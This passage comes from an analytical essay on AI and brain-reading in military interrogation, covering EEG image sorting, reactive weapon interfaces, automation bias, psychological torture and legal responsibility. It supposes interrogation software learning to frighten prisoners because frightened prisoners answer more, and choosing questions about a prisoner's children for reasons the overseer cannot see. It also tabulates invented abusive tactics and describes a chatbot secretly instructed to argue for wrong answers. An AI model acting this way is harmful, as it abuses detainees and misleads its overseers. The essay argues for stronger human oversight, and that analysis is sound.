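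According to the release, there is also evidence that interrogators were already using brain imaging on suspected terrorists, but it names no agency, place or prisoner. Marks drew partly on unpublished statements by an unnamed US interrogator. Those statements may be a reason to investigate, but they do not document a scan.

A footnote in Marks's article, *Interrogational Neuroimaging in Counterterrorism* (2007), quotes the bioethicist Jonathan Moreno, who thought physical coercion could be less invasive than a valid scan in one respect. A prisoner can try to stay silent under pressure, but he can't deliberately control activity in a particular neural pathway. Moreno acknowledged that physical coercion is more frightening and injurious, and many prisoners would presumably choose the scanner over a beating. His concern about invasiveness matters more when the alternative to a scan is a lawful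 interview in which the prisoner can keep his secrets.

#### Did machines replace abuse in India?

Indian police have adopted such techniques, including the brain tests described earlier. Several government committees on police reform expected torture to disappear as interrogation became more scientific, according to The India Forum's *The Use and Abuse of Forensics*. Pressure grew in the 1990s, when a new National Human Rights Commission began to monitor deaths in custody and India signed the UN Convention against Torture. Article 14's *Police Torture & The Truth Machines Of India* explains that investigators then turned to lie detectors and brain tests. They also used narcoanalysis, or questioning someone under the influence of a drug.

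Torture did not disappear. Canada Watch's *Truth telling* (2012) cites a count of 16,836 deaths in custody between 1994 and 2008, many of them from torture, and observes that the new techniques coexisted comfortably with physical abuse. Lokaneeta argues in *The Truth Machines* that the machines failed to replace torture because their use was still focused on extracting confessions. A review of her book, *Coercive police interrogation in India* (2020), notes her comment that investigators used narcoanalysis mainly for economic offences. If police drugged fraud suspects but beat people suspected of other crimes, narcoanalysis could hardly replace torture.

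The Indian evidence has limits. The deaths do not show how much torture there would have been without the machines, so the tests might have spared some suspects. Narcoanalysis is also more invasive than an EEG. But India's experience is a strong reason to doubt that interrogators will abandon violence simply because they have a scientific alternative.

#### Rapport as the alternative

The humane-treatment argument is most persuasive when the alternative is torture. But interrogators can also build rapport, gaining enough of a prisoner's trust that he is willing to talk. Defense News refers to evidence that such interviews are more efficient than those aimed at a confession, and the US Army's interrogation manual already relies on rapport and incentives. A machine therefore has to outperform a patient, lawful interviewer to justify replacing one.

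The same article reports that officials still treat people inhumanely despite this evidence. Interrogators who choose abuse over a more efficient method may also choose it when they have a scanner.

Brain recording could make it harder to build rapport. During a recognition test, the prisoner has to sit still and watch hundreds of pictures, which leaves little room for conversation. If guards force him to wear the recording cap, he may trust the next interviewer less. A prisoner willing to talk can also explain why he recognises a picture of a safe house, for example because he delivered bread there.

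It is less clear whether a talking machine could build rapport itself. People in the clinical experiment described earlier held back less when they believed they were talking to a computer, but mock suspects responded better to avatars they perceived as human. If rapport depends on prisoners believing that someone is listening, an army might be tempted to disguise its software as a person. Prisoners who discovered the deception would have good reason to stop talking.

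### Reading the operator's brain

Another proposal is to keep the person but try to speed him up by reading his brain. DARPA (2019), the Pentagon's research agency, announced work on brain interfaces that need no surgery, which it hoped would let commanders "remain meaningfully involved in dynamic operations that unfold at rapid speed". If this worked, an army could have both speed and human control.

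DARPA had already tried something similar with intelligence analysts, who search satellite images for things like aircraft and helipads. According to *Mind Meld for Sat Sort* (2005), its programme manager, Amy Kruse, claimed that the brain can signal a discovery three times faster than the analyst can respond. DARPA aimed to use this signal to sort images.

*Phase I Analysis Report for UCSD/SoCal NIA Team* (Makeig, 2007) describes a test with three government analysts. The software cut a large satellite image into small overlapping clips and showed them at 12 per second, in bursts of 49. Each analyst watched for helipads while an EEG recorded his brain activity, and pressed a button after each burst to report whether he had seen one. For each clip, a decoder used the EEG to estimate the probability that it contained a target. Two of the three decoders had been trained on the analysts' responses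 to aeroplanes but still worked on helipads, which suggests they were detecting the experience of finding a target rather than a response to one shape.

The analysts also searched other imagery in the ordinary way. The average results per analyst were:

| | Ordinary search | EEG sorting |
|:---|---:|---:|
| Targets present | 113 | 111 |
| Targets found | 28 | 99 |
| False alarms | Not recorded | 3,054 |
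| Minutes taken | 34 | 41 |

The EEG system found about 89% of the targets, but only about 3% of the clips it flagged contained one. The system could still help, because it reduced nearly 16,700 clips to about 3,150. If an analyst spent five seconds on each flagged clip, checking them would take more than four hours, far longer than the search itself.

The comparison also makes ordinary search look worse than it probably is. Makeig's team noted that the analysts had done the ordinary search rather quickly, possibly because of their instructions. The two searches covered different areas, and three people are too few to show how well the system would work in daily use.

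Another result raises doubts about what the EEG added. On a scale where guessing scores 50% and perfect sorting scores 100%, the system scored 88% across all bursts, but only 67% in bursts that contained a target and that the analyst had judged correctly. It was thus much worse at picking the right clip from a burst than at separating targets from non-targets overall. An analyst can already show that a burst contains something interesting by pressing a button, so an EEG is mainly useful if it can identify the clip.

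Later tests had more encouraging results. Seffers reports in *Brainwaves Boost Intelligence* that 12 analysts searched for missile sites and helipads using systems from three teams. Programme documents claimed an improvement of at least 600%, though Seffers does not explain what this measured. Todd Hughes, by then the programme manager, expected the systems to at least double an analyst's search rate, but said the exact gain would not be known until the final tests. DARPA left NGA to decide whether to use any of the systems.

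DARPA used the same idea in a threat-detection kit for soldiers. A camera and software picked out possible threats, and a soldier in an EEG cap viewed about ten of the images per second. According to *Linking human brainwaves, improved sensors and cognitive algorithms to improve target detection* (2012), a DARPA statement, the camera and software alone produced 810 false alarms an hour. Adding the soldier and cap reduced this to five, with 91% of targets recognised. The comparison does not separate the benefit of the cap from that of having a person look at the images, and a soldier without a cap who pressed a button to flag threats might have removed many of the same false alarms.

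These projects assumed that people recognise things better than software, which is no longer a safe assumption. In 2015 an Army neuroscientist still called the brain "a much faster image processor than any computer", according to Defense One's *Mind-reading computer could boost ISR image analysis* (2015). NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* now lists improving its Maven image-analysis models "to meet or exceed human detection" as a programme objective. If software can find the helipads, there is less reason to read the analyst's brain, and his time is better spent deciding what the helipads mean.

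### Can a person control a reaction he has not noticed?

Koecke compares two ways a soldier with a brain implant might control an armed ground vehicle. With an active interface, he looks at the scene, chooses a target and fires by imagining pressing a button. With a reactive interface, he sees a rapid series of images, and the gun fires as soon as the software detects that his brain has recognised a target. The brain's response occurs roughly 250 to 500 milliseconds after the image appears, which Koecke says is before the soldier is consciously aware of it.

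She considers the active interface lawful and the reactive one unlawful:

1. An attacker must distinguish lawful targets from civilians and avoid excessive civilian harm.
2. To do this reliably, he must be able to supervise each decision to fire and stop it.
3. A reactive interface sends the command before he is aware of the decision.
4. He therefore can't stop that shot, although he can switch off the system for later ones.
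5. So he lacks meaningful control, and the weapon is unlawful.

Koecke borrows an example from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, in which a man without a uniform fires his rifle near a platoon to shoot a wolf that took one of his goats. He looks like an attacker. A soldier who pauses might notice the wolf, but with the reactive interface, the gun could fire before the soldier had the chance. Koecke also cites a 2017 experiment in which participants had to engage people with guns and spare those without. Their median error rates were between 5% and 12%, depending on the set-up.

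The second premise is the most disputed. An army could test a soldier in simulations and compare his immediate reactions with his later, considered judgements. If they nearly always agreed, he might not need a veto. Koecke replies that the law requires constant care during an operation, which a test beforehand can't provide. She adds that a reactive system can at best match the same soldier deciding consciously, so letting him decide is an obvious precaution. This is persuasive unless the delay leads to deaths, for example if an enemy fires first. She also admits that her reading is far-reaching, and that one could instead weigh such precautions separately for each attack.

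A designer might try to rescue the reactive interface by adding a short delay in which the soldier could cancel the shot. Let $t_a$ be the moment he becomes aware of the target, $t_v$ the time he then needs to judge it and cancel, and $t_d$ the time he would need to judge it and give a conscious command. If the gun fires at $t_f$, he has a real veto and still saves time only when

$$t_a+t_v\le t_f<t_a+t_d$$

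The operator can save at most $t_d-t_v$. Because he has to judge the target in either case, this is the difference between the time it takes to command a shot and the time it takes to cancel one. If those times are equal, he saves nothing. Most of the reactive interface's speed therefore comes from skipping the judgement he was supposed to provide.

An interface could still help by giving a person better information sooner. Afina (2019) argues in *Human Control Is Essential to the Responsible Use of Military Neurotechnology* that users must always be able to override such a system. She thinks an interface with an override might increase human control over urgent decisions, such as how to respond to incoming missiles. Her view is compatible with Koecke's argument if the person uses the time saved to judge the situation.

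Koecke's objection is weaker when an analyst's brain response flags a satellite image before he has judged it. In the design Hughes described, flagged images go into a smaller folder for further review. The analyst can open one, see that the supposed helipad is a roundabout, and reject it. He can overrule his involuntary first reaction if he has time to check thousands of false alarms.

The analyst has less control over the images his brain didn't flag. In Makeig's test, the system missed about 13 targets per analyst. Nobody can correct these mistakes without looking at the rejected images. An agency could check a random sample of them to estimate how many targets it was missing, though it would still overlook most of those targets.

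The objection would apply in full if the agency sent every flagged image straight to an autonomous weapon. An analyst's unconsidered reaction would then cause an attack, even though the agency could truthfully say that a human had looked at every image. The force of the objection therefore depends on whether the analyst makes a conscious judgement before the harm occurs.

The same problem would arise if an interrogator wore the cap. Suppose software recorded his reactions to a prisoner's answers and automatically marked some answers as suspicious. A reaction might come from experience, but it might also come from the prisoner's accent, and the mark would enter the file before the interrogator could correct himself. Skipping that correction would make interrogation faster, but it would also preserve the prejudices that DCSA wanted its voice agent to reduce.

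A less troubling use would be to monitor the interrogator's own condition. Gielas suggests that interfaces could detect when one soldier is mentally overloaded and pass a decision to a less stressed colleague. An interrogation unit could replace someone who was too tired to judge answers carefully. It could also limit how long each interrogator works, which would not require brain-reading.

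## Arguments for keeping humans in charge

People who want a human in charge of an AI interrogation usually expect that person to catch the software's mistakes, stop it from abusing the prisoner, and answer for the result. A rule can assign these tasks, but whether the person would perform them depends on how people behave around machines and how the law treats those who use them.

### Catching errors

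People often miss an AI's errors even when they could easily check them. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 359 people seven puzzles whose intuitive answers are wrong. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

In the experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles and to argue confidently for the tempting wrong answer to others. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was wrong. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they gave its answer 79.8% of the time.

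In *When the Military Brain Merges with an AI-Neural Interface*, Kamienski applies this figure to soldiers, warning that brain interfaces could steer their reasoning and writing that participants followed incorrect advice nearly 80% of the time. That figure covers only the puzzles on which participants consulted the chatbot. They consulted it on about 53% of the puzzles where it was wrong, so they followed wrong advice on about 42% of them. Some would also have given the tempting answer without help, so the 14-point fall in accuracy is a better measure of the harm. If the chatbot affected only the puzzles on which people consulted it, it lowered their accuracy on those by about 27 points, which is still a lot.

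The chatbot also made people more confident. Those with access to it rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for those working alone, and their confidence did not fall significantly as the chatbot gave more wrong answers. An officer's confidence in a result is therefore poor evidence that he has checked it.

Giving the overseer more time may not help much. In a second experiment, Shaw and Nave limited about half of 485 people to 30 seconds per puzzle. The limit lowered their scores, but they followed wrong advice about as often as people with unlimited time (72% compared with 75%). If an army slowed down its interviews, the overseer would have time to check the software's questions but might not use it.

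Combining money with feedback worked better in a third experiment, with 450 people. One group earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each right answer and learned immediately whether each answer was right. These participants rejected the chatbot's wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the other group. But they got only 45.5% of the puzzles right when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64% on the one puzzle they did without it. Interrogators rarely get this kind of feedback, because nobody can tell them after each interview whether the prisoner knew the information they were looking for. An army could provide feedback in training by using volunteers whose secrets the instructors had chosen, but it would then have to find out whether interrogators kept checking the AI's advice after training.

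In the earlier example of the camp, a brain test flags 116 detainees, of whom only 18 know about the weapons cache. If officers reviewed all 116 and overruled right and wrong results as often as people in the first experiment rejected right and wrong advice, about 95 people would remain flagged, 17 of whom know about the cache. The share who know would rise from 15.5% to only about 18%, or to about 23% with the paid group's rates. The participants were laboratory and online volunteers solving puzzles, so officers' rates could be better or worse.

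### Why a brain score is hard to overrule

There is a reason to expect worse. Anyone can check a puzzle with a pencil, but an officer who sees the word "recognised" can't look into the prisoner's mind. He has to weigh the score against his other evidence. With a test that catches a share $s$ of those who know and wrongly flags a share $f$ of those who don't, the odds that a flagged prisoner knows are

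$$\text{odds}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{s}{f}\times\frac{P(E\mid\text{knows})}{P(E\mid\text{doesn't know})}$$

where $p$ is the base rate and $E$ is everything else the officer has learned, provided that it is independent of the score. If half the prisoners know, $s$ is 90% and $f$ is 10%, a positive result by itself makes the odds nine to one. To get back to even odds, the officer needs evidence that is nine times as likely from an ignorant prisoner as from one who knows.

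A prisoner's denial is weak evidence. If every prisoner who doesn't know the safe house denies knowing it, and so do 95% of those who do, a denial lowers the probability that he knows it from 90% to 89.5%. A baker's ledger showing that he delivered bread there would be much stronger evidence, since it would explain why he recognised the picture. The officer can therefore have good reason to overrule a score, but mostly because of evidence from outside the interview. If he can't get such evidence in time, he will usually have to accept the score unless he knows that the base rate is low.

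One common proposal is for the officer to write down his judgement, with reasons, before he sees the score. This would mainly keep his evidence independent of the score. If he sees the score first, he may interpret the prisoner's nervousness as guilt, then treat that impression as confirmation, and so count the score twice. In the camp where 2% of detainees know about the cache, a positive result raises the probability to 15.5%. Counting it twice would raise his estimate to 62%, as if a second independent test had agreed.

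I can find no reason to doubt that logic, but the experiments described here do not test it.

 

In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), people choose an answer and rate their confidence in it. They then see either the AI's response or a message that it is abstaining, and may change their choice. Since everyone answers first, the study can't show whether answering first helps. It does record each time advice changes someone's mind, and an army could keep the same record. An army could also test whether answering first helps by running an exercise with planted false scores, randomly assigning officers to judge before or after seeing the AI's score, and comparing how many errors each group caught.

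The right verdict will often be that nobody can tell whether the detainee knows something. AI advice may make officers less willing to say so. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate. A form that offered the officer only "knows" and "doesn't know" would make the problem worse.

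A more drastic remedy is to withhold the score from whoever makes the decision. American military courts do this with the polygraph by banning it as evidence. The US Supreme Court upheld the ban in 1998 because there was "simply no consensus" that the polygraph was reliable, as Military Times notes in its article on the Pentagon's new tools. The puzzle experiments offer some support for this approach, since people who consulted the chatbot once or never did about as well as people without one. That support is limited because those people chose how much to use the chatbot. An officer who never sees the score also can't benefit from it when it is right.

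### Stopping abuse

Bradley Moss demanded that automated interviews of people seeking access to secrets have an observer who can stop the interview and enter the room. A prisoner needs such an observer even more, because he can't end the interview himself. But the observer has to recognise abuse, which is harder when it is verbal.

The most detailed guide is the UN Human Rights Council's *Torture and other cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment* (2020), a report by Nils Melzer, then the UN's special rapporteur on torture. It defines psychological torture as methods, techniques and circumstances intended or designed to "purposefully inflict severe mental pain or suffering" without using severe physical pain to do so. The victim must also be powerless to resist or escape, as a detainee normally is. The report groups common methods by the psychological need they attack. Interviewing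 software could use many of them, as the invented examples in the last column illustrate:

| Need | Method in the UN report | What software might do |
|:---|:---|:---|
| Security | Threats against relatives | Tell a prisoner that soldiers will arrest his brother |
| Self-determination | Erratic schedules and contradictory rules | Start sessions at random hours and keep changing what earns a meal |
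| Dignity | Ridicule and exposure of private life | Read out intimate messages from his phone |
| Orientation | Constant light or noise | Control the lamps and loudspeaker in his cell |
| Emotional rapport | Winning trust and then betraying it | Act as a friend for a week, then mock what he confided |
| Trust in institutions | Arbitrary detention without remedy | Announce that each "deceptive" score adds a month, with no appeal |

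The severity of mistreatment depends on how long it lasts, how its parts combine, and how vulnerable the person is. The report warns that acts which seem harmless separately can together amount to torture. An officer with the power to stop a session may miss this buildup, because the software can keep questioning the prisoner after the officer's shift ends. Suppose three officers work eight-hour shifts, and each would stop a session after watching for ten hours. The software could question the prisoner all day and night without any of them stopping it. Somebody has to track what the prisoner has been through in total, or the software needs a time limit that the officers on duty can't extend.

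Software might become abusive without anyone ordering it to. Thomasen (2012) observes in *Constitutionality of Robot Interrogation* that a robot that monitors a person's reactions can respond with flattery, shame or intimidation to get more information. If developers rewarded such a system for every answer it obtained, and frightened people answered more, it could learn to frighten them. Privacy lawyer Amanda McAllister Novak told Defense News that the accusations against Character AI, a company whose chatbots act as companions, illustrate how self-learning voice software can amplify indecent material in its training data. She also fears that criminals could hack military software and use it to hurt people.

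Testing can't fully show how the software would treat a desperate prisoner. Renée Cummings, the criminal psychologist, told Defense News that researchers can't expose someone to extreme torture by an avatar to see the result. Some of the software's behavior will therefore remain unknown until it questions such a prisoner. That is a good reason to have Moss's watcher, who can end a session when the software does something its developers did not expect.

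A human overseer is much less useful when superiors want the abuse or when, as Herb Lin warned, the overseer approves of it. A unit that wanted harsh interrogations could choose an overseer who agreed with them. Even an overseer who objected might achieve little. *Torture and Institutional Design* (Knowles, 2020) describes a group the Obama administration created to interrogate important detainees without coercion and show the rest of the government that this worked. The group sat inside the FBI and depended on other agencies, so it could not effectively promote policy change without direct support from above. A junior officer with a stop button would have far less influence than this group had.

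Lin's point is a reason to choose overseers from outside the interrogation unit, but not to do without them. Traditional interrogation also involves several people who might object, such as the interrogator, an interpreter, a guard and a medic. If each of $n$ people would independently report abuse with probability $r$, the chance that at least one does so is

$$1-(1-r)^n$$

If each person has a 20% chance of reporting ($r$), the chance of at least one report is 59% with four people and 20% with a lone overseer. People in the same unit influence one another, so the real difference is probably smaller. But software that replaced the interrogator and the interpreter would still remove two people who might have refused to take part.

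Red Cross visits could add some protection. The Third Geneva Convention allows delegates to visit prisoners of war and talk to them without witnesses, so delegates could ask them about the software's output. A government could also let delegates compare the prisoners' answers with the session's recording, though the Convention doesn't require this.

### Who answers for what the software says?

Novak began writing about responsibility for machine interrogation as a law student, under the name McAllister. McAllister (2017), in *Stranger Than Science Fiction*, uses the torture droid from *Star Wars* to ask whether the machine, its designers or its operators would be responsible for what it did. She warns of a "vacuum of liability" and proposes an addition to the Convention against Torture that would expressly ban torture by autonomous devices. More recently she told Defense News that, without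 binding rules on military AI, "bad actors will deny any such torture was 'intentional'". Her argument can be set out like this:

1. The Convention covers only severe pain or suffering that somebody inflicts intentionally.
2. When software composes the questions, no person chooses the words that cause the suffering.
3. No court can convict software.
4. The officer who ran it and the company that built it can each claim that they expected only ordinary questions.
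5. A prisoner could therefore suffer as much as any torture victim without anyone being guilty of torture.

The fourth step is the weakest. In the UN Human Rights Council report, Melzer argues that a perpetrator need not want the victim to suffer, as long as severe suffering was a reasonably foreseeable result of what he purposefully did. An officer who has read transcripts in which the software threatens prisoners' families can foresee what will happen if he starts another session. So can a contractor who sets performance targets that reward bullying. Melzer would attribute intent to everyone who contributes knowingly and purposefully, so people could not escape guilt merely by dividing up the work.

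Novak's argument is stronger when the software is cruel for the first time, or when the commander never reads the transcripts. Melzer excludes "purely negligent conduct", yet he concludes that a person acts with intent if they "knew or should have known" that severe suffering would result. These statements are hard to reconcile, because someone who should have known but didn't is ordinarily just negligent. Courts also need not follow his reading, which is a recommendation. The US torture statute requires the offender to have "specifically intended" the suffering, which is harder to prove. A law that punishes only those who knew also gives commanders a reason not to check what the software is doing.

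Under the doctrine of command responsibility in the statute of the International Criminal Court, a military commander can be guilty of crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. But the doctrine requires a crime by those forces, and if interrogation software acted without a human accomplice, a defence lawyer could argue that none of the commander's subordinates had committed one.

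A human overseer partly closes this gap, which is a legal advantage of keeping a person in charge. If he hears the software threaten a prisoner's children and lets it continue, he may be an accomplice, and the commander may be responsible for failing to stop him. But this could also be unfair to an overseer who must approve a question every 20 seconds. He might be blamed for cruelty he had no realistic chance to notice, while the people who set the pace escaped blame.

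The duties of those who order and build the system matter as much as the interrogator's. The Convention against Torture obliges states to keep their interrogation methods under systematic review, with no exemption for methods that use software. The Third Geneva Convention makes the state holding prisoners of war responsible for their treatment, whether or not individuals are also responsible. A state could therefore owe compensation for cruel treatment by a machine even if prosecutors could not prove that any one person intended it.

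We can ask what individuals should have established before using the software. MacIntosh (2017) compares deploying a robot with sending a soldier into battle, since both hand a task to an agent one does not directly control. He thinks law and morality already regulate such relations well, except where the technology's limits affect whether one can responsibly hand over the task. That exception matters here because an army knows roughly how a trained interrogator behaves when a prisoner breaks down, but may not know how new software will behave. Schuller (2019) similarly asks how confidently we can establish in advance that a weapon will hit only the intended people. An official who approved interrogation software without comparable evidence would be to blame for that decision even before the first session began.

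McAllister's proposed ban would remove any doubt that the Convention covers autonomous devices. But if the ban kept the usual requirement of intent, prosecutors would still face the problem of proof she describes. Making it a separate offence to use such software without adequate testing and supervision would address that problem more directly, since prosecutors would only have to prove what the official had failed to do.

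### Is oversight an illusion?

In *Perché pensare che gli esseri umani possano intervenire in una guerra*, the Italian version of an essay published in April, the neuroscientist Uri Maoz (2026) calls it an illusion that people can intervene in an AI-based war, because we don't fully understand how AI works inside. *Measure what the machine does not what it means*, a reply to the essay, describes him as seeing the debate over humans in the loop as a comforting distraction from an "intention gap" between what AI systems calculate and what people understand of it.

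Suppose that during an interrogation the software proposes asking a prisoner how old his daughter is. The officer takes this for an attempt to build rapport and approves it. But the software chose the question because, in earlier sessions, prisoners who had just heard about their children became frightened and talked. The officer has time to read the question and the authority to reject it, but he doesn't know the reason for it. Asking the software might not help, since its explanation could be wrong.

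The reply to Maoz proposes measuring a system's behaviour instead of its intentions. In this example, a reviewer who didn't understand the software's inner workings could still compare the transcripts and notice that questions about family nearly always followed a refusal to answer. We judge human interrogators partly by their behaviour too, because we can't read their minds. But the method works only for behaviour that has already occurred, so some prisoners would have suffered before the pattern became clear.

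The school strike in Minab is also a poor example of the intention gap. According to the reply, a preliminary US military investigation found that the strike relied on outdated intelligence that did not reflect the school's civilian status. Public satellite images would have shown a sports field next to the building. AI tools processed intelligence during the campaign, but a person could have caught this error by looking at a recent picture, without knowing what any software intended.

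Maoz's argument does not support removing the human. If nobody can tell what a system is trying to do, taking away the person who might notice the damage leaves the danger in place. Anyone arguing for removal must also claim that people make the system worse. An article in War Room (2026), the online journal of the US Army War College, argues something close to this. It predicts that people working at machine speed will bundle decisions together, defer too much to AI or change settings without permission, undermining the system while keeping at best an illusion of control. Global Security Review's *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) disputes that this describes the campaign against Iran, where it says human judgement remained central to targeting. Even if the War Room article is right about combat, its argument depends on a speed that interrogation rarely requires.

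The choice in interrogation is mostly between improving oversight and not using the system. Limiting the software to analysis would reduce its influence on the interrogator but not remove it. Annett and Giordano (2026) write in *Losing the Loop* that AI shapes how people make decisions at every level of autonomy, even the lowest, which consists of tools that aggregate data and detect patterns. For example, an officer who asks all the questions himself may still base them on a summary the software wrote.

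Better oversight is worth pursuing where somebody can check an output without understanding how the software produced it. Soldiers can search a farmhouse that a decoder identifies, and a translator can compare a transcript with the recording. But if a decoder classifies a prisoner as intending to attack someone after his release, no search can confirm it, and keeping him locked up prevents anyone from finding out whether it was wrong. An officer reviewing that result would have little to go on except the score, so Maoz's argument becomes a reason to leave the decoder out of the decision.
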